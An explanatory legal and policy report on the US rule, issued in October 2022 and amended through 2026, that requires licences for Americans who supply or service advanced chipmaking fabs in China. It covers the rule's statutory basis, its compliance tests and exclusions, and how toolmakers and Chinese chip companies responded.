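# The US rule against Americans supporting advanced chipmaking in China (October 2022)

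## What the rule does and the legal authority behind it

The United States restricts exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). On October 7, 2022, BIS issued a large package of new controls to limit China's ability to buy advanced computer chips and to make its own. Most of the package restricts goods, software and technical knowledge, but section 744.6(c)(2) of the EAR, the US-persons rule, restricts what people and companies may do. Since October 12, 2022, it has required US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States, to get a licence before supplying an advanced chip factory in China, facilitating such a supply, or servicing the factory's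 equipment. The requirement applies even if nothing else in the transaction is American.

A chip factory, or fab, puts silicon wafers through hundreds of steps. Machines lay down very thin films, print patterns on them with light, etch away the unwanted material and measure the result. A handful of companies make the best of these machines, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The toolmaker's engineers install and tune each machine, then come back for years to maintain it and replace worn parts. Without those visits, a fab is likely to have more downtime and more defective chips. Some of the engineers are American, including some who work for non-American companies.

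### The October 7 package

BIS put new entries on the Commerce Control List, its list of items that need a licence for some destinations. The entries cover high-performance chips of the sort used for artificial intelligence, computers that contain those chips, and certain chipmaking machines, mainly ones that deposit layers of material in a vacuum. BIS also extended its authority over foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations that it had already blacklisted. It also added end-use controls, which depend on what an item is for. For example, a supplier needs a licence to send an unlisted valve or drum of solvent to a Chinese fab if the supplier knows it will help to make advanced chips there.

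These controls apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". An item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States or of US origin. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, explained in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that foreign-made items can also be subject to the EAR because of the US content inside them or the US technology, software or equipment used to make them.

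Item controls don't cover an etching machine that a Japanese company builds from Japanese parts and designs, with no American technology behind it. Before October 2022, they also didn't cover an American engineer who flew to China to install it, unless the engineer knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence. The US-persons rule fills this gap by applying the licence requirement to the engineer. In *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), the law firm ArentFox Schiff listed this rule among the package's parts as a single "immense" restriction.

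In the preamble to the October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) forecast 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the controls on advanced chips and computers, but only five from the main clause of the US-persons rule. That is surprisingly few for a requirement that covers every American in a large foreign industry. BIS probably expected people to stop the work rather than apply. ArentFox Schiff, only half joking, gave a similar explanation for BIS's low estimate of 25 applications a year under the fab end-use controls, suggesting that companies would get discouraged and give up.

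### US persons and support

The definition of "US person" covers three groups. The first is citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals (including refugees and people with asylum), wherever they live. The second is companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. The third is any person in the United States, so a French engineer counts while visiting California but not after leaving the country. A subsidiary that an American company incorporates in Singapore is not a US person under this definition, though its American employees are. The controls can also apply to foreigners abroad who act for and on behalf of a US person, as Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf pointed out in an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

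"Support" has a broad general meaning and a narrower one for chips. The general definition, in section 744.6(b)(6), covers four kinds of conduct:

- shipping an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another
- transferring such an item within a country
- facilitating either of these
- performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist a prohibited end use, which takes in buying, storing, financing, freight forwarding and negotiating.

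The chip rule covers shipping or transferring items, facilitating either, and servicing, which includes installation. Unlike the weapons rules, it does not extend to any employment that benefits the facility. An American who keeps the books at a Chinese fab is therefore outside the rule, though the same job at a missile factory would be covered by the weapons rules. BIS later confirmed that the chip rule does not cover clerical work.

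### From weapons to chips

The practice of controlling what Americans do, separately from what they export, grew out of efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. BIS recounted the history in the Federal Register (2024). In 1991, under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, the Commerce Department restricted Americans' activities in connection with nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. An executive order of November 1994 directed the department to continue restricting them.

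These early controls depended on what the person knew. In the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, section 744.6 (*Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons*) barred a US person from exporting an item "where that person knows" that it will go into one of the listed weapons. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and deliberately avoiding the facts does not excuse a person. But someone who honestly had no reason to suspect a weapons use did not violate the rule.

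Congress wrote the practice into law in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4812(a)(2) of title 50 of the US Code instructs the President to control the activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to six specific subjects: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military intelligence services", but not chips. The military intelligence entry is quoted from the original wording, which LegalFix reproduces in *Authority of the President*.

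BIS carries out the instruction through section 744.6(b) of the EAR, which forbids US persons to support the listed weapons programmes without a licence. In January 2021 BIS extended the ban to cover support for military-intelligence users in China and several other countries. The October 2022 rule relies on section 744.6(c), under which BIS may issue an "is informed" notice telling US persons that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" support for one of the prohibited ends. Once BIS has given notice, the licence requirement applies whether or not the person suspected anything. BIS can notify one company about one customer, and if it does so orally, it must follow up with a letter within two working days. It can also notify everybody by publishing an amendment to the EAR.

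In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) informed all US persons that helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China could involve support for weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and so needed a licence.

BIS requires the licence even if the US person cannot determine the precise end use. It gave China's policy of military-civil fusion as the reason. The policy aims to remove the barriers that separate civilian research and industry from the armed forces and their suppliers. BIS argued that this makes it harder to tell which items will end up in a weapons programme, so a control that depends on the seller's knowledge becomes less effective.

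The rule still depends on what a person knows, but that knowledge now concerns the fab rather than weapons. In the version in force in August 2026, which appears in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, as *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the main clause applies to an item that a person knows will help to make chips at a fab that produces advanced ones. For certain chipmaking machines, shipping requires a licence whatever the end use, even without that knowledge.

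### Does the weapons argument hold?

BIS had evidence linking chips to weapons. Weapons designers use fast computers to model nuclear explosions and simulate missile flight, and better chips make those computers faster. In 2015 BIS blacklisted China's National University of Defense Technology because BIS believed the university's Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which contained American processors, were used for nuclear explosive work. In 2021 it blacklisted the chip developer Phytium and six other organisations for supporting China's military modernisation or its weapons programmes. BIS also cited an April 2021 forecast by the US intelligence community that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

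The evidence of weapons use is decent for supercomputers at particular institutions but thinner for chip factories (fabs). The 28 organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out in the October package are mostly universities, supercomputing centres, AI companies and chip designers. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is not among them. The Tianhe supercomputers ran on American processors, which shows that weapons designers want good chips but not that a Chinese fab was making them. BIS did not estimate how much of an advanced fab's output goes to weapons work, and it acknowledged that the same equipment makes chips for communications, health care and transport.

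BIS can reply that military-civil fusion makes such an estimate close to impossible, and that "could involve" does not require one. That seems right as a reading of the regulation, but the reasoning has no obvious limit, since many civilian industries make things that a weapons laboratory could use. The statute's phrase "relating to specific" nuclear devices and missiles might supply a limit, if it means that the activity must connect to an identifiable weapon. It might also only introduce the list. BIS did not address this question in its preamble.

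The weapons argument also does not match the purposes of the package as a whole. BIS wrote at length about artificial intelligence, surveillance of Chinese citizens, electronic warfare and faster military decision-making. Those purposes were enough to justify controls on items, but the 2018 Act allowed controls on people only under six headings, and an ordinary army was not one of them. BIS therefore had to justify the US-persons rule almost entirely on the basis of weapons of mass destruction, and it is fair to suspect that it relied on them partly because little else in the statute fitted.

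BIS did not formally invite public comments until the rule was already taking effect. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first.

Weinstein and Wolf wrote that with these controls, BIS placed support for advanced chipmaking "on the same legal and policy footing" as support for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. They described whether the two belong under the same "could involve" authority as a critical topic of debate, but said they would not address it. Their subject was whether existing export controls could also govern AI systems, and they observed that section 744.6 already has the structure for that once someone decides what to control.

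The chip rule has the same legal footing as the rules against supporting weapons programmes, but BIS policy treats a fab as a possible route to a weapon, not as a weapon itself. Under the current eCFR text, BIS must refuse an application to support a weapons programme if the help would make a material contribution, while some chip applications get case-by-case review. The ban on supporting chemical and biological weapons also applies worldwide, whereas the chip rule covers only China and a limited group of other destinations.

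Allied governments that want to copy the US-persons rule may need new legislation or their own version of BIS's argument. Wolf told the commission that after the Cold War, catch-all controls on services covered only weapons of mass destruction, and that allied countries' export laws are largely limited to those older purposes.

### The wider authority of December 2022

Two months after the chip rule, Congress widened the list's sixth heading from foreign military intelligence services to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", the wording now in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4812*. It did so through section 5589(b), originally an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, of the annual defence authorisation act. In a press release, *Commerce Proposes Restrictions on U.S. Persons’ Support for Foreign Military, Intelligence* (2024), BIS called its plans under this section the broadest expansion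 of presidential export control authority since the 2018 Act. It said Congress wanted to stop Americans from assisting services that threaten international peace or spy on dissidents, journalists and US citizens.

BIS proposed two rules under the new authority in July 2024. One would require licences for US persons who support military users, military production or intelligence agencies in countries of concern. The other deals with police and security services. One of BIS's examples of what the military rule might cover is helping an electronics company that is developing certain listed chips ordered by a targeted country's armed forces. The military link in that example doesn't depend on the chips being used for nuclear simulation, because the armed forces are the customer. The military rule would also cover far less than the 2022 rule does, since a fab that sells to phone makers would fall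 outside it.

The same proposal would settle whether the controls on US persons cover published information and fundamental research. BIS described its longstanding policy as being that they do not, but Weinstein and Wolf had read the controls as applying even to open-source technology. The chip rule now expressly excludes such material, and the proposal would add an express exclusion to the weapons prohibitions.

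BIS had not adopted the military and intelligence proposal by August 2026, when section 744.6(b)(5) still covered only military-intelligence uses and users. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) described the agency as relatively inactive for most of the preceding year and a half. The Commerce Department's regulatory agenda still lists the measure as a proposed rule due within a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The 2024 text reserved section 744.24 for intelligence users, but in November 2026 BIS gave that number to a new control on chips for overseas data centres, so the text will need at least some redrafting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new control.

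The October 2022 rule is still interim, and the agenda lists a final version as pending. BIS has revised the chip notice several times since 2022 without changing its legal basis to the authority that Congress added. As of August 2026, BIS still justified the notice on the ground that help for advanced chipmaking could involve support for weapons of mass destruction.

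## How to work out whether an activity needs a licence

A US person needs a licence to ship an item, facilitate its shipment or service it if the item is not subject to the EAR, the fab or the tool is of a kind BIS restricts, and no exclusion applies. BIS has changed most parts of that test since October 2022. The eCFR lists five amendments to section 744.6 since then, in January and October 2023, April and December 2024, and January 2025.

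The data-centre rule of November 19, 2026 appears not to have changed section 744.6, since neither the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions US persons. The text that the eCFR displayed in August 2026 is therefore very probably still in force.

### Is the actor a US person?

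The definition of a US person is the same as in 2022. A company organised under US law has to check everything it does against the rule. If a foreign company merely employs some US persons, only those employees have to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the rule of October 2023, suggested that these employees could exclude themselves from restricted work or apply for a licence.

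Americans' foreign colleagues don't need a licence under section 744.6, but BIS warned that it could blacklist foreigners who do the restricted work themselves or direct Americans to do it.

### Is the item outside the EAR?

The US-persons rule, section 744.6, covers only items that are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items that are subject to the EAR fall under section 744.23, the fab end-use control from the same package, whatever the sender's nationality. An American who repairs a foreign machine with an American-made spare part has to consider section 744.6 for the repair, while the part falls under section 744.23.

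Technical knowledge also counts as an item. BIS warned that a person who acquired technology or source code in the United States may need a licence to share it with Chinese nationals. An engineer whose job at a Chinese fab is allowed under the US-persons rule can therefore still break the EAR by explaining, without a required licence, a process learned in the United States.

The EAR have also come to cover more foreign-made products since 2022. A foreign-made product with a small share of controlled US content is normally not subject to them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that allowance for one specified kind of lithography machine (the machines that print patterns with light), so any US content can bring such a machine under the EAR. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then widened the rules on foreign products that depend on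 US technology. A tool that a supplier classified as foreign in 2022 may now be subject to the EAR, so the supplier needs to check again.

### Is the act shipping, facilitating or servicing?

The 2022 text had nine clauses, one for each combination of these three acts with three situations: a fab known to be advanced, a fab whose level was unknown, and a sensitive tool. BIS did not define "facilitating", so an American at a Chinese fab could reasonably have feared that almost any useful work counted.

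BIS narrowed the rule on October 28, 2022, sixteen days after it took effect, by which time some companies had already withdrawn American staff. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), the rule applies to people who do one of three things:

- authorise a shipment or transfer
- carry out the delivery
- service the item, which includes maintaining, repairing and refurbishing it.

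BIS excluded administrative and clerical work, such as arranging for shipment or preparing financial documents, and development and production work that is not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for an advanced fab. The rule therefore does not ban employment at a Chinese fab in itself. For example, it does not cover an American process engineer who studies why a fab's wafers have defects, at least until the job extends to repairing the machines or approving new ones.

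The 2022 guidance exempted clerical work only "absent evidence of knowledge of a violation", so a clerk who knew that a shipment was illegal could not rely on the exemption. In April 2024 BIS moved the guidance into the regulation, where the exclusion for clerical work no longer has that condition.

In October 2023 BIS explained that facilitating a shipment means making it easier by helping to bring it about. A commenter had asked about eight activities. BIS replied that five were not facilitation: back-office services, order processing, invoicing, legal and compliance advice, and referring business to non-US persons. This holds only if administrative or clerical staff do the work, and only to carry out somebody else's decision. Two more activities were acceptable because they supported shipments that BIS had already authorised. The eighth, management oversight, needs a licence if it involves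 deciding on restricted shipments.

The rule is harder to apply to senior executives. BIS declined to presume that an American chief executive facilitates every restricted sale the company makes, and said it would consider the executive's role and what they knew or should have known. BIS may also treat a deliberate effort to limit what the executive knows as a violation.

### What does the fab make?

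In 2022 BIS treated a fab as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, with non-planar transistors (ones that rise above the wafer's surface) or at a production node of 16/14 nanometres (nm) or less
- NAND memory, the kind that stores files in phones and solid-state drives, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, half-pitch being half the distance between repeated features on the chip.

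A facility is covered if it makes even one qualifying product. The item doesn't have to be for that product, since the main clause applies to any chipmaking at the facility. BIS treats each building as a separate facility. If a company makes 14 nm chips in one building and 28 nm chips in the next, a supplier can serve the second building without a licence, after checking that the item will stay there. If both production lines are in one building, the restriction applies to the whole building.

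The October 2023 rule combined the three thresholds into one defined term, "advanced-node integrated circuit". A commenter had pointed out that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, so BIS tied that phrase to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap. BIS also replaced "fabricates" with "production" so that the rule would cover research fabs that do late-stage engineering or early manufacturing without making chips in volume. The rule does not cover buildings where people only design chips.

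The DRAM threshold has changed twice since October 2022. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced half-pitch with measures of how small and how densely packed the memory cells are. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) revised the definition again, taking effect on January 16, 2025, with compliance required from January 31. The 18 nm half-pitch figure no longer determines whether a DRAM fab is advanced, and the current test is in section 772.1 of the EAR.

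Location and ownership also matter. The 2022 rule covered mainland China and Hong Kong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau in January 2023 because of the risk that goods would pass through it to the mainland. In October 2023 it extended the rule to every destination in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include Russia, Belarus and Venezuela as well as China. By April 2024, BIS had also limited the clauses on fabs to fabs whose owner or ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Those clauses no longer cover a South Korean company's memory fab in China, though they did in 2022.

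### Unknown chip levels and sensitive tools

If a supplier knows that a fab makes chips but cannot find out how advanced they are, the rule requires a licence for chipmaking and test equipment, materials, software and technology that match an entry in Category 3 (electronics) of the Commerce Control List. It doesn't require one for an ordinary pump or valve that matches no such entry.

BIS expects people to make a real effort to find out whether an activity needs a licence by checking public information, market data, what the item can do and the customer's own statement of its end use, which is useful but not conclusive. They can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular fab. One commenter predicted that companies would abandon lawful sales when they couldn't tell what a fab made, and BIS shared the concern. In discussing the matching clause in section 744.23, BIS also wrote that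 Chinese companies that are open about their capabilities will be less affected. A secretive fab therefore bears some of the harm, but a supplier still loses the sale if that fab makes mature chips.

The strictest clause covers particular tools, regardless of what the fab makes. In 2022 these were the machines listed in a new control-list entry, 3B090, along with their software and technology. Most of the machines were for depositing metal layers. A US person needed a licence to ship one to China, facilitate such a shipment, or service one anywhere in the country. In October 2023 BIS moved the machines into older entries and added more, including some for etching and for growing silicon layers, and it has revised the list since. Shipping a listed tool still requires a licence regardless of end use, but servicing one now requires a licence only if the fab is advanced or, under the separate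 clause above, if it is Chinese-owned and it isn't known whether it is advanced.

### Does an exclusion apply?

BIS allows no licence exceptions under the chip rule, so the standing permissions elsewhere in the EAR cannot be used. Instead, BIS has written exclusions into section 744.6. It added the most important one in October 2023, after a commenter objected that no ally restricted its own citizens in this way. BIS wanted to reduce companies' incentive to avoid hiring Americans for work that allied governments control or may come to control.

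Since November 17, 2023, the chip rule has not applied to individuals who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6, which are BIS's lists of allied and partner countries. A:5 includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The company must not be majority-owned by an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Dutch toolmaker with a Chinese majority owner would not qualify. The exemption depends on which company the person is working for, so a freelancer can service a machine for a Japanese company without a licence but need one to do the same job for a Chinese company.

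The exclusion covers individuals, not companies. BIS called it an exclusion "for companies" in reply to one comment, but the regulation refers to a "natural 'U.S. person'". Under that wording, an American toolmaker still needs a licence to ship a foreign-made part that is not subject to the EAR to an advanced Chinese fab, even if the employee who approves the shipment does not need one.

BIS also excludes assembly, testing and packaging, as long as these steps don't change the chip's technology level. Other exclusions cover US government employees and support contractors on official duties, and law enforcement and intelligence operations.

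### How will BIS review an application?

In 2022 BIS reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant made a persuasive case. But it reviewed applications case by case for fabs in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country.

In October 2023 BIS introduced a presumption of approval for licence applications where a foreign-made item outside the EAR could do the same job. Refusing a licence achieves little if the fab can buy a substitute. By April 2024 BIS had replaced the presumption with case-by-case review, which is still the policy where an equivalent item is available without a licence under the chip rule. Reviewers consider the technology level, the customers, the applicant's compliance plan and whether a contract already exists.

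The current wording is unclear. The presumption of denial applies to D:5 destinations "and" to entities headquartered there, while "all other applications" get case-by-case review. Every shipment under the chip rule goes to Macau or a D:5 destination, so few applications would qualify for case-by-case review unless the presumption also requires a Chinese (or other D:5) owner. On that reading, an American company applying to ship a listed tool to a South Korean-owned fab in China still gets case-by-case review, as in 2022.

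Applicants select "reexport" in SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, and enter "U.S. person activity" as the special purpose. They don't need a purchase order before applying. Licences generally last four years.

BIS's forecast of five extra applications a year covered only the 2022 clause on shipping items to a fab known to be advanced. It gave no separate figures for facilitation, servicing, sensitive tools or fabs whose status is unknown. Its itemised forecasts for the whole package add up to 1,685, against a stated total of 1,700, so it can't have expected many applications from the activities it didn't itemise.

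### Four examples

Suppose that in each case the fab is in China and Chinese-owned, and the machine is not subject to the EAR.

An American engineer employed by ASML services a Dutch-made machine at a fab that produces 14 nm logic chips. Under the 2022 text, the engineer needed a licence, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. The engineer no longer needs a licence, because ASML has its headquarters in the Netherlands and has no Chinese majority owner. American-made parts for the repair can still require a licence under section 744.23, and Dutch export rules apply separately.

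A green-card holder who works for an advanced Chinese fab and approves the purchase of a Japanese etching tool very probably needed a licence to do so in 2022 and still does. One could argue otherwise because the guidance refers to authorising a shipment, whereas a buyer authorises a purchase. The general definition of support does mention "buying", but in the part about contracts and employment, which the chip rule leaves out. The argument is still risky under BIS's explanation of facilitation, because approving the order directly helps bring about the shipment. The exclusion for employees of allied companies doesn't apply, because the employer is Chinese. The practical course is to leave the decision to a colleague who is not a US person.

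The rule's text of October 12, 2022 did not make clear whether an American in the same fab's accounts department needed a licence to prepare invoices for the tool. The guidance of October 28 put this work outside the rule unless there was evidence that the employee knew of a violation, and the current regulation expressly excludes it. If the same person also decides which tools the fab buys, that decision needs a separate assessment.

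The licence requirement has changed since 2022 for an American who services a foreign deposition machine at a fab when nobody outside will confirm how advanced its chips are. In 2022 the work required a licence if the machine matched a Category 3 entry, as most chipmaking equipment does. Today it depends on the American's employer. An engineer working for a Japanese toolmaker needs no licence, while one working for a Chinese service company does. If the engineer from the Chinese company can establish that the building produces only older chips, no licence is needed, even for a machine on the sensitive list. In 2022, establishing this would have removed the requirement for an ordinary machine but not for one in entry 3B090.

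## How companies and American employees responded

Companies had only five days to prepare for the US-persons rule, which took effect on October 12, 2022, and BIS did not clarify its limits until October 28. The big toolmakers stopped work before studying the text, and several Chinese companies likewise had their American staff stop work before studying it.

### The toolmakers withdraw

Some engineers seem to have left before the rule took effect. According to Asia Times, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported on October 10 that American engineers from KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had started leaving Chinese fabs over the weekend. An investor told the business magazine Caixin that Lam had also stopped supplying equipment and parts to Chinese customers on October 10, and another said that all of Lam's engineers at those customers had left the country. Caixin's report appeared in Sixth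 Tone's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions*. Both investors spoke anonymously, and neither worked at Lam.

On October 12, Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were withdrawing or preparing to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips. Bloomberg could not tell which restriction had caused this. BIS had just put YMTC on its Unverified List, which names foreign companies that BIS has been unable to check and limits their purchases of American technology.

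The US-persons rule may have been the smaller reason for the three American companies' response, since most of what they sell is probably subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and so falls under other parts of the October package.

ASML's response is better evidence of the rule's own effect, because its machines contain little US technology and the company could keep shipping most of them from the Netherlands. But on October 12, its US managers told American staff to stop serving any customers in China until further notice. The instruction, which eeNews Europe quoted, covered direct and indirect servicing, shipping and support, and applied to US citizens, green-card holders and foreigners living in the United States.

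ASML's managers knew that the rule was narrower than their instruction. *Tech war* (Pan, Cao and Qu) reports that they described the rule as a ban on certain services to advanced fabs and wrote that ASML was still working out which fabs those were. Monique Mols, ASML's head of corporate communications, confirmed to Koc (2022) that the memo was genuine and called the pause a precaution.

### Lost sales

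On October 12, Applied Materials (2022) estimated that the new regulations would reduce its sales in the quarter ending October 30 by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, or about 6% of the $6.65 billion it had expected. It lowered its forecast by only $250 million because supply-chain improvements offset part of the loss, according to Printed Electronics Now's *Applied Materials Revises 4Q of Fiscal 2022 Business Outlook* (2022). The rules were in force for little more than three weeks of that quarter, so the effect on a full quarter could have been larger.

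Lam expected to lose $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, according to a summary on the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2022 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2022). The site put Lam's 2022 revenue at $17.2 billion, with 30% coming from China. On those figures, Lam would keep slightly more than half of its Chinese revenue even if it lost $2.5 billion.

ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors on October 19 that the direct effect on shipments in 2023 would be limited. In ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), he put the possible indirect effect at around 5% of the company's order backlog, or roughly €1.9 billion. These orders came from Chinese fabs that met BIS's thresholds for advanced chips. ASML could still deliver the machines, but a fab has little use for a lithography machine without the American equipment for the other steps.

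None of these figures measures the effect of the US-persons rule alone. Applied's estimate covers equipment, parts and services under the whole package, and ASML's 5% comes from other suppliers being unable to ship.

### The choices open to a company

A toolmaker could withdraw everyone, give the work to staff who were not US persons, apply for a licence or wait for guidance.

Withdrawal removed the legal risk at once, but it caused downtime for the customer, because fabs run day and night, and the supplier risked losing the customer. Toolmakers were fairly well placed to replace Chinese orders in October 2022. Wennink said that ASML had more demand elsewhere than it could meet, and S&P Global expected the American toolmakers to redirect capacity to other customers.

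Giving the work to staff who were not US persons kept the machines running. This worked for ASML and Tokyo Electron, which are not US persons themselves, but it helped Applied, Lam and KLA much less, because an American company is itself a US person no matter which employees it sends. Even at ASML, an American manager who arranged the handover took some legal risk at first, and BIS's later guidance on such referrals protected only clerical staff.

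Applying for a licence made most sense for a fab in China with an owner from the US or an allied country. BIS would probably refuse a licence for a Chinese-owned fab, and the applicant would have to stop work while waiting for a decision.

Waiting for BIS to explain the rule did little harm if the explanation came quickly, and ASML temporarily stopped work while it waited. But a company that kept working in the meantime put its American employees at legal risk, because the rule applied to them personally.

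### Why companies did more than the rule required

ASML's instruction covered all of China, including fabs that make only older chips. RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022) gave a practical reason for this. Employees may work on several projects at once, so telling all the Americans to stop is much quicker than setting up controls that keep each of them away from restricted work.

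The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had not published a list of advanced fabs. Several companies asked for one, complaining of "untold hours" spent investigating customers. They said two exporters could reach different conclusions about the same fab, which put the more cautious one at a disadvantage. BIS replied that it generally shared their preference for naming companies on the Entity List, its main blacklist, but that the list would never be complete, so suppliers would still have to do their own checks.

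In the same rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) wrote that it "regrets that companies may have paused or ceased activities" that it had not restricted, and encouraged them to ask when in doubt. BIS expected over-compliance to decline, as it had after the agency published guidance on an earlier set of rules about military customers, but gave no figures for that earlier decline. The advice to ask is sensible, but it was not much help to companies in October 2022, when they had five days to prepare.

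### Which work resumed

As of October 19, 2022, ASML could still ship all its lithography machines to China except the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. It could also send most American-made spare parts to most mature fabs without a licence.

It is unclear when ASML let its American staff serve Chinese customers again. It could let them serve fabs it knew to be mature as soon as it finished its own assessment, because the rule required no licence for ordinary servicing there. They gained a general legal basis for serving advanced fabs on November 17, 2023, when the exclusion for people who work for companies from allied countries took effect.

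Foreign-owned fabs in China got relief sooner. S&P Global reported in October 2022 that Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and Intel had each received one-year permission to keep supplying or operating their Chinese plants.

BIS also issued one-year authorisation letters to companies whose supply chains the package had disrupted. One company, which sent parts, software and technology to China for making crystal pullers, the machines that grow silicon ingots, told BIS that its engineers had been advised to cease all operations and that it could not survive without a licence. BIS would not say whether this company received a letter, because such decisions are confidential by law. BIS called the letters a short-term bridge, and later replaced them with ordinary licences and a temporary general licence that ran until the end of 2025. These letters and licences mostly concerned the control on items for making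 chip tools in China, not the US-persons rule.

Applied, Lam and KLA had no comparable way to resume work at advanced Chinese-owned fabs such as YMTC's. They needed individual licences, which BIS would refuse by default. Licensing decisions are confidential, so it is hard to know whether BIS granted any.

### Americans at Chinese companies

On October 16, 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that the people affected included at least 43 American citizens in top posts at 16 listed Chinese semiconductor companies, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site that summarised the article. The Journal based its count on company filings and official websites. The posts ranged from vice president to chief executive and chairman, and almost all of the people holding them had moved to China after years at American chip or equipment companies.

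The count leaves out unlisted companies, permanent residents and ordinary engineers. Nikkei Asia wrote more loosely of hundreds of executives and professionals, and Gordon (2022) repeated that figure in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*. But an American executive at a Chinese chip company was not necessarily doing anything the rule restricts. Cao's similar review in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* found dozens of Americans, some at companies such as Amlogic and 3Peak, which design chips but do not run advanced fabs.

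Cao also noticed that the rule does not mention employment. Bloomberg's article of October 12 wrongly described the regulations as banning Chinese companies from employing American citizens without a licence.

Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, acted within a day or so. It told its American engineers to stop research and development work immediately, according to a single source cited in Pan's *Tech war* article in the South China Morning Post. A Naura spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that American staff had suspended work with customers the company thought were covered by the rule and continued their other tasks. This is close to what the rule required. If Pan's source was right, Naura went well beyond the rule, which restricts supplying and servicing tools for fabs, not designing the tools.

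On October 24, the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical posts to leave, and that several had already left. The newspaper's four sources could not say how many people this would affect, according to Malay Mail's *China's YMTC asks core US employees to leave* (2022). One person told the newspaper that resigning was right for the company and for the employees' own legal safety, according to Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*. The Fox Business headline overstates the report, which concerned only core technical staff.

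An executive at a state-backed chipmaker in Shanghai said the company had told its American staff to work from home while it negotiated the exit of several who would not give up their passports. It had also withdrawn a job offer to an American. In the remarks, relayed by Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*, the executive called this an effort to "de-Americanise the teams".

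### What happened to AMEC's executives

In October 2022, seven senior managers and researchers at Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes etching machines, were US citizens, including its founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, according to a review by the Wall Street Journal. AMEC does not run a fab, but an American who approved the sale of one of its machines to an advanced Chinese fab would have needed a licence if the machine was outside the EAR. Over the next three years, the company reported several changes among its American leaders.

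AMEC's annual report for 2024 showed that Yin had given up US citizenship and become a Chinese national again, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*. In a filing of January 8, 2026, the company announced that Yin planned to sell a 0.046% stake to pay taxes connected with the change, but it did not give a reason for the change itself. Yin was then 82 and still chairman, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026).

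Du Zhiyou, who had been with AMEC since its founding in 2004, resigned as a director in 2023 but stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee. Another American director, Huang Qing, left the company. Both gave personal reasons, according to Lilian Zhang in another *Tech war* article. A Chinese citizen resigned from the board at the same time, so nationality may not explain all three departures.

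In September 2024 two more Americans at AMEC, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, gave up their status as core technical personnel, again for personal reasons. Ni also stepped down as a vice-president. Both remained employees, and the company said the changes would not significantly harm its research, as Shen reported in *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*.

The rule plausibly caused these moves, but the executives' stated reasons do not confirm this. Giving up a board seat or vice-presidency could remove an American from decisions about restricted sales. It is harder to see why the rule would require someone to give up a core technical title, since development work alone does not need a licence.

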